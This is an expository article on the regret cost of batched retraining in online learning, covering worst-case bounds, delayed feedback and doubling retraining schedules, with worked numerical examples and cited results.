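# Batched Retraining in Online Learning: Its Cost in Regret and the Value of Frequent Updates

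## What is batched retraining, and how does it differ from learning online?

Batched retraining means updating a decision rule only at set times, such as once a week or once a year. Much of applied machine learning works this way. Engineers train a model, put it into use, collect records of how it performed, and train its replacement some months later. Online learning, the mathematical theory of learning from a stream of data, begins with a learner that revises its rule after every observation. ("Online" does not refer to the internet here.) A learner that has to wait between updates will sometimes repeat a mistake that it could have corrected with data it had already collected. How much the delay hurts performance depends on where the data come from and how much of them the learner sees.

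### Rounds, losses and regret

Online learning proceeds in rounds. In each round the learner makes a decision, suffers a loss (a number that measures how bad the decision was), receives feedback, and updates its rule before the next round. The horizon, T, is the total number of rounds. The theory need not assume anything about the source of the data, which may be a fixed probability distribution or an adversary who picks each round's data to do the most harm.

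Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces the subject with a guessing game. An adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, the adversary reveals it, and the learner pays the square of the difference. A reasonable strategy is to guess the average of all the numbers revealed so far, and 0.5 in the first round, when there are none. But is a total loss of 12, say, good or bad? That depends on the sequence, because nobody can guess an erratic one cheaply. The usual yardstick is therefore regret: the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single fixed choice in hindsight. If xₜ is the decision in round t and ℓₜ the loss function of that round, then

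Regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ) − minᵤ Σₜ ℓₜ(u),

where u ranges over the fixed choices.

For example, suppose the numbers over four rounds are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. One learner updates its average after every round, while another can update only after every second round.

| Round | Number | Guess, updating every round | Loss | Guess, updating every two rounds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.1600 | 0.50 | 0.1600 |
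| 2 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.50 | 0.0900 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.85 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.0000 | 0.85 | 0.0025 |
| Total | | | 0.1925 | | 0.2750 |

The best fixed guess is 0.8, which would have had a total loss of 0.02. So the first learner's regret is 0.1725 and the second's is 0.255. Nearly all of the difference comes from round 2, when the second learner has to repeat its uninformed first guess although it has already seen a 0.9.

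One sequence proves little, because the ranking can reverse on another. On the numbers 1, 0, 1, 1, the learner that updates every round guesses 1 in round 2, when the number is 0, and ends with a regret of 0.86, while the slower learner ends with 0.25. This dependence on the sequence is one reason theorists usually work with minimax regret, the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee in the worst case. A guarantee for a particular strategy must also hold for every sequence. Orabona proves that the running-average strategy's regret in the guessing game never exceeds 4 + 4 ln T, which is about 37 over 3,650 rounds, or 0.01 a round. When regret grows more slowly than T, as it does here, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice or falls below it.

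### Three settings: experts, convex optimization, bandits

In the experts problem, the learner chooses one of N options each round and then sees the losses of all of them. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2018) gives the classic example of an investor who picks one of N financial advisers to follow each morning and by evening knows how well each adviser's advice would have done. The learner may also choose a probability distribution over the options and incur the expected loss.

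Online convex optimization replaces the list of options with a continuous range. The learner picks a point in a convex set (one without holes or dents) and then learns about a convex loss function. A function is convex if its value halfway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. The guessing game is an example, as is tuning the weights of a linear model under squared error. The learner may see the whole loss function or only its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) at the chosen point.

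A bandit problem, named after slot machines, again has N options, called arms, but the learner sees only the result of the arm it chose. In the adviser example, this happens when advisers charge for their advice, so the investor hears only from the one she paid. A bandit learner must sometimes try an arm that looks inferior, because it has no other way to find out whether that arm is better than it looks. In the stochastic version, each arm has a fixed average reward, and the gap, Δ, is the difference between the best arm's average and another arm's. In the adversarial version, the losses can follow any pattern.

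In each setting, the "decision" may be a rule. For a model that screens loan applications, the learner chooses the model's weights in each round, and regret compares its choices with the single best set of weights in hindsight. This is the natural way to interpret "decision" for a system that people retrain.

### The batching constraint

*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) divides a horizon of T rounds into M batches using update times t₁ < t₂ < … < t_M = T. With t₀ = 0, batch j runs from round tⱼ₋₁ + 1 to round tⱼ, and its length is bⱼ = tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁. During batch j, the learner can use observations only from rounds up to tⱼ₋₁. If all batches have the same length b, then b alone describes the schedule.

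Under yearly updates, the decision on day 400 can use only the results of days 1 to 365. The results of days 366 to 399 stay in a log and don't affect any decision until day 731. The last update comes at the end of the horizon, so with M batches, only M − 1 updates can improve a later decision.

A frozen rule can still respond to its inputs. A spam filter trained in January gives different answers to different emails in June. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) describes such an algorithm for contextual bandits, bandit problems where the learner sees some information about each case, the context, before it chooses. The policy stays the same for a whole batch, but the algorithm applies it to the current context in every round. A frozen rule can also follow a plan. In the policies that Perchet and colleagues designed with clinical trials in mind,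 each batch uses both treatments equally often until the evidence favours one of them. The order of treatments within a batch does not depend on how its patients respond. However, a frozen rule cannot drop a treatment halfway through a batch because it is going badly.

Authors disagree about how much a "batched" learner must hold fixed between updates. In *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, Yu and Oh (2026) single out learners that delay only their use of rewards. Such a learner revises its reward-based estimate only at updates, but between them it can still choose actions using running tallies of the contexts it has seen and the actions it has taken. Yu and Oh reserve "strictly batched" for methods that cannot react even to earlier contexts in the same batch. They argue convincingly that delayed rewards don't justify this extra restriction,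 because the learner has already seen those contexts. At the other extreme, *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) studies an adversarial bandit learner that must play the same arm for an entire batch. A regret bound for one of these learners may not hold for another.

### Delay, switching budgets, mini-batches and offline learning

The setting closest to batched retraining is delayed feedback. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) uses a protocol in which the feedback from each round arrives some number of rounds later, and the learner makes a fresh prediction every round from whatever has arrived. The simplest case is a fixed delay of D rounds, as in *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (2025). Nothing arrives during the first D rounds, and after that one result arrives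 per round, always D rounds old. With D = 365, the learner can update every day from the second year on, but its newest data is always a year old. The yearly retrainer gets nine useful updates in ten years, but right after each one its rule reflects all the data up to that point.

Batching is nonetheless a special case of variable delay. Qiao and Wu treat each result as delayed until its batch ends, so in a yearly batch the first day's result waits 364 days, the last day's waits none, and the average wait is 182 days. This lets them apply algorithms for delayed feedback to the experts problem and to online convex optimization. The approach doesn't work for their bandit problem, because their learner is not allowed to try new arms while earlier results are outstanding, as a bandit learner with delayed feedback is.

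A switching budget limits how many times the learner may change its action, but the learner sees every result as it arrives and chooses when to switch. Altschuler and Talwar describe the switches as carrying no penalty but limited in number. If a model starts to fail in February, a learner with a switch left can use it then, whereas one that retrains yearly keeps the failing model until the end of December. Ruan, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design*, therefore class a limit on policy changes as a looser constraint than batching for the same number of changes. That comparison concerns changes to the policy, the rule for choosing actions. A batch learner whose rule is to alternate between two treatments changes its action constantly while the rule stays the same, so a cap on action changes would forbid it.

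Batched retraining is different from training on mini-batches. A mini-batch is a small group of training examples over which a training algorithm averages before it adjusts the model's parameters. One yearly retraining may go through many thousands of mini-batches, but none of the intermediate models is used to make decisions. Altschuler and Talwar, however, use "mini-batching" for a technique that groups the rounds themselves into blocks, which is batching in the sense used here.

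Offline learning is the case M = 1, where the learner never updates while the system is in use. In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) describe a range from offline learning to fully online learning, where M = T. They call the offline end "batch learning", the older name for training once on a fixed collection of data. Ruan and colleagues use the same phrase for learning in M batches.

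### Who sets the schedule

In most of this literature, the learner must choose when to make a limited number of updates. An equal schedule spaces them evenly, a geometric schedule makes each batch a constant multiple of the one before, and a minimax schedule spaces the updates to minimise worst-case regret. For example, over 3,650 rounds with ten batches, the equal schedule updates every 365 rounds. A geometric schedule whose update times grow by a factor of about 2.27 makes its first update after round 2 and its ninth after round 1,607, then leaves the rule unchanged for the remaining 2,043 rounds, which is more than five years if each round is a day. Gao and colleagues also distinguish static schedules, which the learner sets before the first round, from adaptive ones, in which it uses earlier results to decide when each batch ends.

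Qiao and Wu instead let the environment choose the update times. Their learner is batch-aware if it is given all the update times in advance, and batch-oblivious if it finds out that a batch has ended only when it ends. For example, if a company retrains every January, its learning algorithm is batch-aware because it can plan around the dates the company has set.

Models are retrained in batches mostly for practical reasons. A clinical trial treats a group of patients together and uses their outcomes to design the next phase, and a crowdsourcing platform may release its workers' labels only after checking a whole set of them. Retraining itself can also take a lot of work, because a team may have to run data pipelines, pass privacy checks and, as Yu and Oh note, have people validate the result.

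### A system in use for ten years

A hypothetical system that makes one decision a day for ten years makes 3,650 decisions, ignoring leap days. Its operators could retrain it daily, weekly, every 30 days or yearly. The table shows what each interval implies, based on simple arithmetic rather than data from an actual deployment.

| Batch length b (days) | Number of batches M | Updates that affect a later decision | Average age of the newest usable feedback (days) | Greatest age (days) |
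|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,650 | 3,649 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 522 | 521 | 4 | 7 |
| 30 | 122 | 121 | 15.5 | 30 |
| 365 | 10 | 9 | 183 | 365 |

The ages hold for any full batch after the first. (Neither 7 nor 30 divides 3,650 evenly, so those schedules end with short batches of 3 and 20 days, respectively.) The system has no feedback to use during the first batch, so under yearly retraining it makes 365 decisions, a tenth of the total, before it has learned anything from use. A real system would normally start from a model trained on older records, so the formal set-up probably makes the first year look worse than it would be.

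At a thousand decisions a day instead of one, the horizon becomes 3.65 million rounds and each yearly batch contains 365,000 of them, while M stays at 10.

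## How much regret do fixed update times add when nothing is assumed about the data?

The ten-year system gets nine useful updates on a yearly schedule and 3,649 on a daily one. The highest estimate of the regret added by updating less often comes from assuming nothing about the data. Under that assumption, equal batches of length b multiply the minimax regret in online convex optimization by √b, which is about 19 for yearly updates. Short proofs show that a learner can achieve this regret and that none can do better.

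### Gradient descent with one update per batch

Online gradient descent is the standard algorithm for convex losses. After round t the learner computes the gradient gₜ of the loss at its decision xₜ and moves a short way in the opposite direction. If that takes it outside the convex set, it goes to the nearest point inside:

xₜ₊₁ = nearest allowed point to (xₜ − ηgₜ).

The number η is the step size. Suppose that no gradient is longer than G and that no allowed point is farther than R from where the learner starts. Fix any competitor u in the set. Going to the nearest allowed point never increases the distance to u, so

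‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − u‖² − 2η gₜ·(xₜ − u) + η²‖gₜ‖².

Convexity means that the learner's excess loss over u in round t is at most gₜ·(xₜ − u). Rearrange the inequality to isolate that term, then add up all the rounds. The distances cancel in pairs, apart from the first and the last, which leaves

Regret ≤ R²/(2η) + (η/2) Σₜ ‖gₜ‖² ≤ R²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

A smaller step size η increases the first term and decreases the second. Their sum is smallest at η = R/(G√T), and the regret is then at most RG√T.

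Qiao and Wu run the same argument on batches. The learner plays one point xⱼ throughout batch j, adds up the gradients it collected there, and takes a single step. For the purposes of the proof, a batch is one round whose gradient may be as long as bG. There are M = T/b such rounds, so

Regret ≤ R²/(2η) + (η/2) · M · (bG)² = R²/(2η) + ηG²bT/2.

The best step size is now R/(G√(bT)), and the regret is at most RG√(bT). Having fewer rounds reduces the √T factor to √M, but every mistake counts b times, so the factor becomes b√M = √b·√T.

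A yearly learner needs a step size about 19 times smaller than a daily learner's. With the daily learner's step size, its regret bound would be (1 + b)/2 = 183 times the daily one, which guarantees nothing over ten years. *Slow Learners are Fast* (2009), an early analysis of gradient descent with delayed feedback, offers the intuition that a delay of n rounds acts like a learning rate n times larger.

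### Why no algorithm avoids the penalty

Could a cleverer algorithm get around the √b? Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Minimax Regret of Switching-Constrained Online Convex Optimization*, prove that it could not. (Their learner may even choose when to make its M − 1 changes, so the result covers fixed dates too.)

Let the decisions be points in the unit ball, meaning all points within distance 1 of the origin, in two or more dimensions. The loss in round t is wₜ·xₜ, where the adversary picks a vector wₜ of length at most 1. Write W for the sum of all these vectors. The best fixed decision in hindsight is the unit vector pointing directly away from W, with a total loss of −‖W‖. Therefore

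Regret = Σₜ wₜ·xₜ + ‖W‖.

The adversary wants to keep the first term from going negative while making W as long as possible. At the start of batch j the learner commits to xⱼ. The adversary then chooses a unit vector wⱼ at no more than a right angle to xⱼ, and at no more than a right angle to Wⱼ₋₁, the sum of everything it has played so far. It plays wⱼ in every round of the batch. In three or more dimensions there is always a vector perpendicular to both. In the plane, two half-planes with edges through the origin always share at least one direction. The learner's own loss is then never negative, and

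‖Wⱼ‖² = ‖Wⱼ₋₁‖² + 2b wⱼ·Wⱼ₋₁ + b² ≥ ‖Wⱼ₋₁‖² + b².

Each batch adds at least b² to the squared length, so after M batches the squared length is at least Mb² = bT and the regret is at least √(bT) = T/√M. On the unit ball, R and G both equal 1, and gradient descent from the centre guarantees a regret of at most T/√M. The minimax regret for linear losses on the unit ball is therefore exactly T/√M whenever M divides T.

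The penalty remains even if the adversary can't see the learner's decision before picking the loss. In a construction by Qiao and Wu, a fair coin decides the losses of each batch. For example, the decision could be a number x between −1 and 1, with one coin flip each year on 1 January. Heads makes the loss x on every day of that year, and tails makes it −x. The yearly learner has to choose x before the flip, so its expected loss is zero whatever it chooses. The best fixed choice in hindsight gains 365 times the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. Over ten flips the expected difference is 2.46, so the expected regret is about 898.

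On the same coin flips, gradient descent with daily updates and the daily step size takes about four months to cross from one end of the interval to the other after the coin changes sides, then spends the rest of the year at the correct end. Its expected total loss is about −3,070, and its regret is about −2,170. The factor of 19 compares two guarantees, each against the sequence that is worst for that schedule, so it doesn't predict how the two learners would compare on the same data. On this sequence, the gap in total loss is nearly three times the gap between the guarantees.

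The adversary is somewhat realistic. For example, a spammer who finds a wording that gets past a filter can keep using it until the filter's next update.

The yearly learner's regret is so high because it waits between updates, not because its rule changes very little. *Online Convex Optimization with Continuous Switching Constraint* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2021) limits the total distance the decision can move but not the number of updates. Under this limit, gradient descent with a smaller step achieves the best possible order of regret. On the unit ball, a yearly learner makes nine moves of length at most 2, for a total of at most 18. If the same total distance is spread over daily steps, the first bound in this section gives a regret of at most 110, compared with 1,154 for the yearly learner.

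### Ten years of worst-case data

The table applies √(bT) to the running example, on the unit ball with gradients no longer than 1. The figures are calculations from the formula. (The short last batches of the weekly and 30-day schedules change them by less than 1.)

| Update every | Minimax regret over 3,650 days | Average per decision | Multiple of daily | Days until the average falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
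| 1 day | 60 | 0.017 | 1 | 100 |
| 7 days | 160 | 0.044 | 2.6 | 700 |
| 30 days | 331 | 0.091 | 5.5 | 3,000 |
| 365 days | 1,154 | 0.316 | 19.1 | 36,500 |

A rule that never leaves the centre of the ball can have a regret of 3,650, so yearly updating removes about two thirds of that and daily updating removes 98%. The average regret, √(b/T), still tends to zero for any fixed b, but it takes b times as long to reach a given level as it does with daily updating. The yearly learner needs 100 years to reach the average that the daily learner reaches in 100 days, and 3,650 years to reach the average that the daily learner reaches in ten years.

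Since b/T = 1/M, the average regret is also 1/√M, so it depends only on the number of batches. At a thousand decisions a day, the yearly learner collects a thousand times as much data, but its worst-case average regret stays at 0.316 because it still has ten batches and an adversary can change the losses when the batch changes. A learner that updated after every one of the 3.65 million decisions would reduce its average to about 0.0005.

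### Batches of unequal length

Real schedules slip. In the gradient descent proof, nothing required the batches to be equal. If batch j has length bⱼ, its gradient has length at most bⱼG, and the bound becomes RG‖b‖₂, where

‖b‖₂ = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b_M²)

is the 2-norm of the list of batch lengths. Qiao and Wu prove a matching lower bound, up to a constant, for every possible schedule.

Squaring makes long batches expensive. If the team misses one January, so that one batch lasts two years, the yearly figure rises from 1,154 to 1,264. If a team updates daily for nine years but freezes the model for one, the figure is 370 instead of 60, and nearly all of it comes from the frozen year. For a given number of batches, equal lengths make the 2-norm as small as possible. The ten-batch geometric schedule described earlier, whose last batch runs for 2,043 days, has a 2-norm of about 2,275, almost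 twice that of the calendar schedule. (For bandits with fixed average rewards, Qiao and Wu use a different measure, which compares each batch with the amount of data before it.)

The regret bound for the experts problem also depends on the 2-norm. The classic algorithm, Hedge, keeps a weight on each of the N experts, chooses an expert with probability proportional to its weight, and shrinks each weight exponentially in that expert's loss. With batches, Hedge updates the weights once per batch, using each expert's total loss over the batch. Its regret is at most ‖b‖₂√(½ ln N) when losses lie between 0 and 1. For an investor with sixteen financial advisers, the bound is 71 with daily updates and 1,359 with yearly updates.

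For two experts, coin flips again show that regret of order ‖b‖₂ is unavoidable on every schedule. To get the extra √(log N) for more experts, Qiao and Wu divide the horizon into about log₂ N stages. Binary labels place each expert in one of two halves in each stage, and a random half does well in each batch. Some expert is therefore in the better half in every stage. The construction needs enough batches to fill the stages, which requires the longest batch to be at most of order ‖b‖₂/√(log N). For equal batches, this means that log N is at most of order M.

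Adversarial bandits are harder still, especially under Qiao and Wu's rule of one arm per batch. They analyse EXP3, a version of Hedge that divides each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that arm, which makes its loss estimates right on average. Noise in these estimates raises the regret bound to ‖b‖₂√(2N ln N). With only four arms and yearly updates over ten years, the bound is about 3,840, more than the 3,650 that a learner could lose by being wrong every day. Their lower bound is of order ‖b‖₂√N, provided that the longest batch is at most of order ‖b‖₂/√N. For equal batches, this condition holds roughly when there are no more arms than batches. With more arms than batches, the learner runs out of batches before trying every arm, and the regret grows in proportion to T.

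Much of this regret comes from the one-arm rule. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019) lets the learner play different arms within a batch. With update times fixed in advance, the best achievable regret is then √(T(N + b)) up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(TNb) under the one-arm rule. For four arms and yearly updates, leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is 1,160 instead of 2,308. The learner can try every arm during the year, so the remaining regret comes mostly from waiting for the next update. The formula also implies that batches no longer than the number of arms raise the regret by at most a factor of about √2. Monthly updates therefore add little for a learner with thirty arms, because exploring that many arms already causes high regret.

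### A learner that does not know the schedule

The best step size depends on ‖b‖₂, so choosing it seems to require knowing all the update dates in advance. A batch-oblivious learner does not know them, perhaps because each update has to wait for an audit or for another team's data.

Theorists usually handle an unknown quantity with a doubling trick: they guess its value, tune the algorithm to the guess, and restart with a larger guess if the quantity exceeds it. Qiao and Wu show that the obvious version can perform very badly. It runs in stretches that double the number of batches each time, and its guess for the sum of squared batch lengths in each new stretch is the sum over all earlier batches. In one example, 64 batches of one round each are followed by 64 batches of 64 rounds each, for a total of 4,160 rounds. The two experts have no losses in the short batches. In the long ones they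 take turns, with one losing in every round of a batch and the other in every round of the next.

When the long batches begin, the algorithm's guess is 64 and the true value is 262,144, so its learning rate is 64 times too high. After the first long batch, it puts nearly all its weight on the expert that has just done well, and that expert then loses for 64 rounds in a row. This makes the weights equal again, and the cycle repeats. By the end, the learner has lost 3,072 and each expert has lost 2,048, so the regret is 1,024. Hedge with the right learning rate would have kept regret to at most 301. With longer versions of the same sequence, the naive learner's regret stays near a quarter of T, while the properly tuned learner's grows only as T^(3/4).

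Their fix is to track the squared batch lengths. The learner keeps a neutral choice throughout the first batch, then guesses that the squared lengths will total twice the square of that batch's length. After each batch, it adds the new squared length to a running sum. When the sum reaches the guess, the learner restarts with a new guess of twice that sum. In the example, a single long batch raises the guess from 64 to 8,194.

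That one batch can still overshoot the guess by any amount, and the learner can't respond until the batch is over. But if the regret in any round is at most L, a batch of length bⱼ can add at most Lbⱼ, and bⱼ is never larger than ‖b‖₂. The measured sums at least double from one restart to the next, so their square roots grow at least geometrically, and the last few make up most of their total. The total regret is therefore of order ‖b‖₂, with no extra logarithmic factor. Qiao and Wu's lower bounds apply even to learners that know the dates, so knowing the schedule in advance reduces worst-case regret by at most a constant factor.

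### When the losses curve

A fully online learner can have regret much lower than √T if every loss curves upward. A loss is λ-strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangents by at least λ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. The squared error in the guessing game satisfies this with λ = 2. For such losses, gradient descent with step size 1/(λt) has regret of order (G²/λ) ln T. Qiu, Esposito and Zhang (2025) note in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* that no algorithm can improve on that order.

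The batched version takes one more pass through the earlier proof. Strong convexity lets us subtract (λ/2)‖xₜ − u‖² from each round's excess loss. If the learner's step after batch j is 1/(λtⱼ), where tⱼ is the number of rounds so far, the subtracted terms cancel every remaining distance to u. Only the squared gradients are left:

Regret ≤ (G²/2λ) Σⱼ bⱼ²/tⱼ.

For equal batches the sum is b(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M), which is at most b(1 + ln M). An adversary can force regret of this order by repeating one loss function throughout each batch, because the learner is then playing an M-round game in which every loss counts b times. Batching therefore multiplies the small regret of full online learning by about b·ln(T/b)/ln T, which is nearly b when there are many batches.

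In units of G²/2λ, the bound for the ten-year system is 8.8 with daily updates, 48 with weekly updates, 161 with updates every 30 days and 1,069 with yearly updates. The yearly bound is about 122 times the daily one, rather than 365 times, because the logarithm grows over only ten batches. Curvature also helps the yearly learner very little, because a logarithmic rate and a square-root rate are almost the same after only ten updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 is 2.93, and √10 is 3.16.

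In the guessing game, for example, gradient descent with step size 1/(λt) is just the running average. Suppose the hidden number is 1 every day of the first year, 0 every day of the second, and continues to alternate yearly. A learner that updates its average once a year has a regret of 434 after ten years. If the number instead alternates daily, a learner that updates daily has a regret of 2.7 after the same period.

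Because of the division by tⱼ, a freeze of a given length adds more to the sum when it comes early. With yearly batches, the first year contributes 365 and the tenth contributes 36.5. By the tenth year the learner already has nine years of data, so one more year can't move its decision very far. With ordinary convex losses, the bound RG‖b‖₂ counts a batch of a given size the same whether it comes early or late.

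### The same rates with delayed feedback

Batches and delays have much the same effect on worst-case regret. Let V(T) be the minimax regret of a fully online game over T rounds, with the kind of loss functions discussed above. With equal batches of b rounds, the minimax regret is b·V(T/b). The learner can guarantee at most this regret by treating the average loss of each batch as a single round, as Chen and colleagues do, and the adversary can force it by repeating the same loss throughout each batch.

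An old method for delayed feedback, which Qiu and colleagues trace to Weinberger and Ordentlich in 2002, gives the same formula. If every result comes 364 days late, the method runs 365 separate learners, one for each calendar date. The learner for 1 January plays once a year and gets each result just in time for its next turn. Each learner plays ten rounds, so their total regret is at most 365·V(10). On the unit ball that is 1,154, the same figure as for yearly retraining, although results wait 364 days here and only 182 on average in a yearly batch.

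Maintaining 365 learners is impractical, and Qiu and colleagues note that the method does poorly in experiments. A single learner that takes a gradient step whenever a result arrives achieves regret of the same order. *Parallel Online Learning* (2011) gives such a learner a regret bound proportional to √(dT) for a delay of d rounds, and an average error of order d log T/T when the losses are strongly convex.

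When delays vary, the relevant quantity for convex losses is their total. In a batch of length b, the waits add up to b(b − 1)/2. Summing over batches gives a neat identity that Qiao and Wu use:

T + 2 × (total delay) = ‖b‖₂².

Yearly updates over 3,650 days give a total delay of 664,300 days. The number of days plus twice the total delay is 1,332,250, which is the square of the 2-norm of the update intervals, about 1,154. Algorithms that adapt to the total delay as it accumulates therefore achieve the 2-norm rate without knowing the schedule, both for convex losses and for experts.

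The table compares the rates, leaving out constants and, for batched bandits, logarithms.

| Setting | Update every round | Equal batches of length b | Every result d rounds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex losses | √T | √(bT) | √(dT) |
| Strongly convex losses | ln T | b(1 + ln(T/b)) | d ln T |
| Experts | √(T ln N) | √(bT ln N) | √(dT ln N) |
| Bandits, arms may vary within a batch | √(NT) | √((N + b)T) | √(NT) + √(dT ln N) |
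| Bandits, one arm per batch | √(NT) | √(bNT) | not applicable |

The fixed-delay bandit rate comes from *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022). Zimmert and Seldin (2019) had already proved the general version in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*. Their version replaces dT with the total delay and matches the lower bound up to constants. The first term is the regret from seeing one arm at a time, and the second is the regret from waiting. For four arms and yearly batches, the first is about 121 and the second about 960, so waiting accounts for most of the bound.

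For strongly convex losses, the older bounds depend on the longest single delay, which can make them far too pessimistic. One result delayed for most of the decade would ruin the guarantee even if the other 3,649 arrived immediately. Qiu and colleagues replace the longest delay with the largest number of results outstanding at any time, which in this case is 1. They compare the learner's decision with the one it would have made if every result had arrived. Each missing gradient can shift the decision in round t by at most G/(λ(t − 1)), so a gap in the data matters less as the record grows. Their algorithm's regret is also at most on the order of ln T plus the square root of the total delay. For yearly batches this second guarantee is better, since √664,300 is about 815, while 364 ln T is close to 3,000.

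All these rates assume that the data may change at the worst time for the learner. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that a delay multiplies the regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it when the data come from a fixed random source.

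## How often must a predictor be retrained when the world does not change?

If every example comes from the same fixed source, a model that stops learning doesn't get worse, but it misses the improvement that newer data would have brought, which usually shrinks as the data accumulate. Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates* that, over T rounds, about log₂ T well-timed retrainings keep the total loss within a factor of two of retraining after every round. For the ten-year system, that means twelve retrainings instead of 3,649. The yearly schedule has nine, and how well it does depends mostly on how much data the model had on its first day.

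### The area under the learning curve

In each round, the learner receives an input, predicts its label with the current model, and then receives the true label. It may retrain at most S times. Sima and colleagues treat retraining as a black box that takes past examples and returns a model. For an unchanging world, they assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that some rule in the class the learner chooses from labels every example correctly. The best fixed rule then has zero loss, so regret equals total loss.

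The learning curve L(n) is the expected loss, on a fresh example, of a model trained on n examples. A learner that retrains after every round makes its prediction in round t with a model trained on t − 1 examples, so its expected total loss is

L(0) + L(1) + … + L(T − 1),

which is the area under the learning curve. A learner that retrains only after rounds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_S has a constant expected loss between retrainings, and its total is

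τ₁L(0) + (τ₂ − τ₁)L(τ₁) + … + (T − τ_S)L(τ_S).

On a graph, this is the area under a staircase. Each step starts on the curve when the model is retrained and stays level until the next retraining, while the curve keeps falling. The area between the staircase and the curve is the extra loss from retraining less often. This picture requires a fixed source, because only then is L(τ) the model's expected loss on every later example, however long the batch lasts.

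### Retraining at 1, 2, 4, 8

Suppose that the learning curve never rises and the learner retrains after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The model trained after round m, where m is 2 or more, stays in use for the next m rounds and has an expected total loss of m·L(m) over those rounds.

In the m/2 rounds just before that retraining, the fully online learner used models trained on fewer than m examples, so it lost at least L(m) in each round, or (m/2)·L(m) in all. The loss in the new batch is therefore at most twice what the fully online learner lost in those earlier rounds. The earlier rounds matched to different retrainings don't overlap. That leaves rounds 1 and 2, where the loss is L(0) + L(1), at most twice what the fully online learner lost in round 1. The doubling schedule's total loss is therefore at most twice the fully online learner's.

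The factor of two can't be improved for this schedule. If the loss stays at 1 until the model has more than 1,024 examples and then drops to zero, the doubling learner loses 2,048 and the fully online learner loses 1,025. Smoother curves give smaller ratios. With L(0) = 1 and L(n) = 1/n for n ≥ 1, the totals over 3,650 rounds are 12.8 for the doubling learner and 9.8 for the fully online learner. With L(n) = 1/√n instead, they are 143 and 120.

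The proof does not require any rule to fit perfectly. If the best rule has loss L*, the same argument applies to L(n) − L*, which also never rises, so the schedule at most doubles the excess loss over L*.

Doubling also saves a lot of computation, since retraining usually takes longer on more data. *The Challenger* (2025), which studies when to switch to a model built on a new data source, compares evenly spaced and geometric schedules, assuming that the computation for each training run grows as a power of the amount of data. If computation is proportional to the number of examples, daily retraining on all past data processes about 6.7 million examples in ten years, yearly retraining 16,425, and doubling 4,095.

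*Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski and Schmaus, 2026) uses the doubling rule in a system tested on Snowflake's database engine. A small language model handles the easy rows of a query and passes doubtful ones to a larger model. The system refits its estimate of the small model's reliability whenever the number of labelled examples has at least doubled.

### Does more data always help?

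The theorem needs a learning curve that never rises, but some real curves do rise. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) reports learning curves for a range of standard methods on 265 classification datasets. About 14% of the curves were significantly "ill-behaved", meaning that they rose somewhere or were not convex. The share was 1.5% for decision trees, 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons (simple neural networks) and 45.7% for quadratic discriminant analysis. One known pattern is a peak in the error rate when the number of training examples is close to the number of features.

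The doubling theorem doesn't require convexity, so these figures overstate the problem for it. Sima and colleagues also note that the curve may fluctuate by a constant factor, which weakens the guarantee by a constant factor.

More data provably helps on average for some classical methods. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, show this for fitting a normal distribution with unknown mean and covariance. Once there are enough examples for the expected loss to be finite, each further example reduces it, and by less than the one before. The result assumes that the data are normally distributed, and Sellke and Yin cite earlier examples in which more data hurts because the assumed family of distributions is wrong.

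### When a handful of retrainings is enough

The doubling schedule works without knowledge of the curve's shape or even T. A learner that knows more can sometimes retrain far less often. If L(n) falls like n^(−α) for some α below 1, about log log T retrainings are enough.

Not every problem has such a curve. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) studies yes-or-no classification with a perfect rule in the class, where the learner may pick any rule consistent with the data. When such learners succeed, their error falls at one of four rates: exponentially, as 1/n, as log n/n, or arbitrarily slowly. Exponents below 1 are common when predictions are real numbers. For some classes, including bounded linear predictors, Sima and colleagues give a guarantee of order n^(−1/(p+1)), up to logarithms, where p measures how rich the class is.

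Rare cases can also make loss fall as a slow power law. In the simplest model in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026), a learner masters a situation the first time it comes up. Its loss after n examples is the probability that the next situation is new, which is Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ, where pₖ is the probability of situation k. With K equally likely situations, this is about e^(−n/K). With a long tail of rare situations, it falls as a power law with exponent a/(a + 1), which is always below 1. A larger a means a thinner tail.

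The schedule for such curves makes every batch cost about the same. Leave out constants, and say that the untrained model loses at most 1 per round. The first batch then costs at most A = τ₁. A batch that runs from τᵢ to τᵢ₊₁ costs at most τᵢ₊₁/τᵢ^α, which equals A if

τᵢ₊₁ = A·τᵢ^α.

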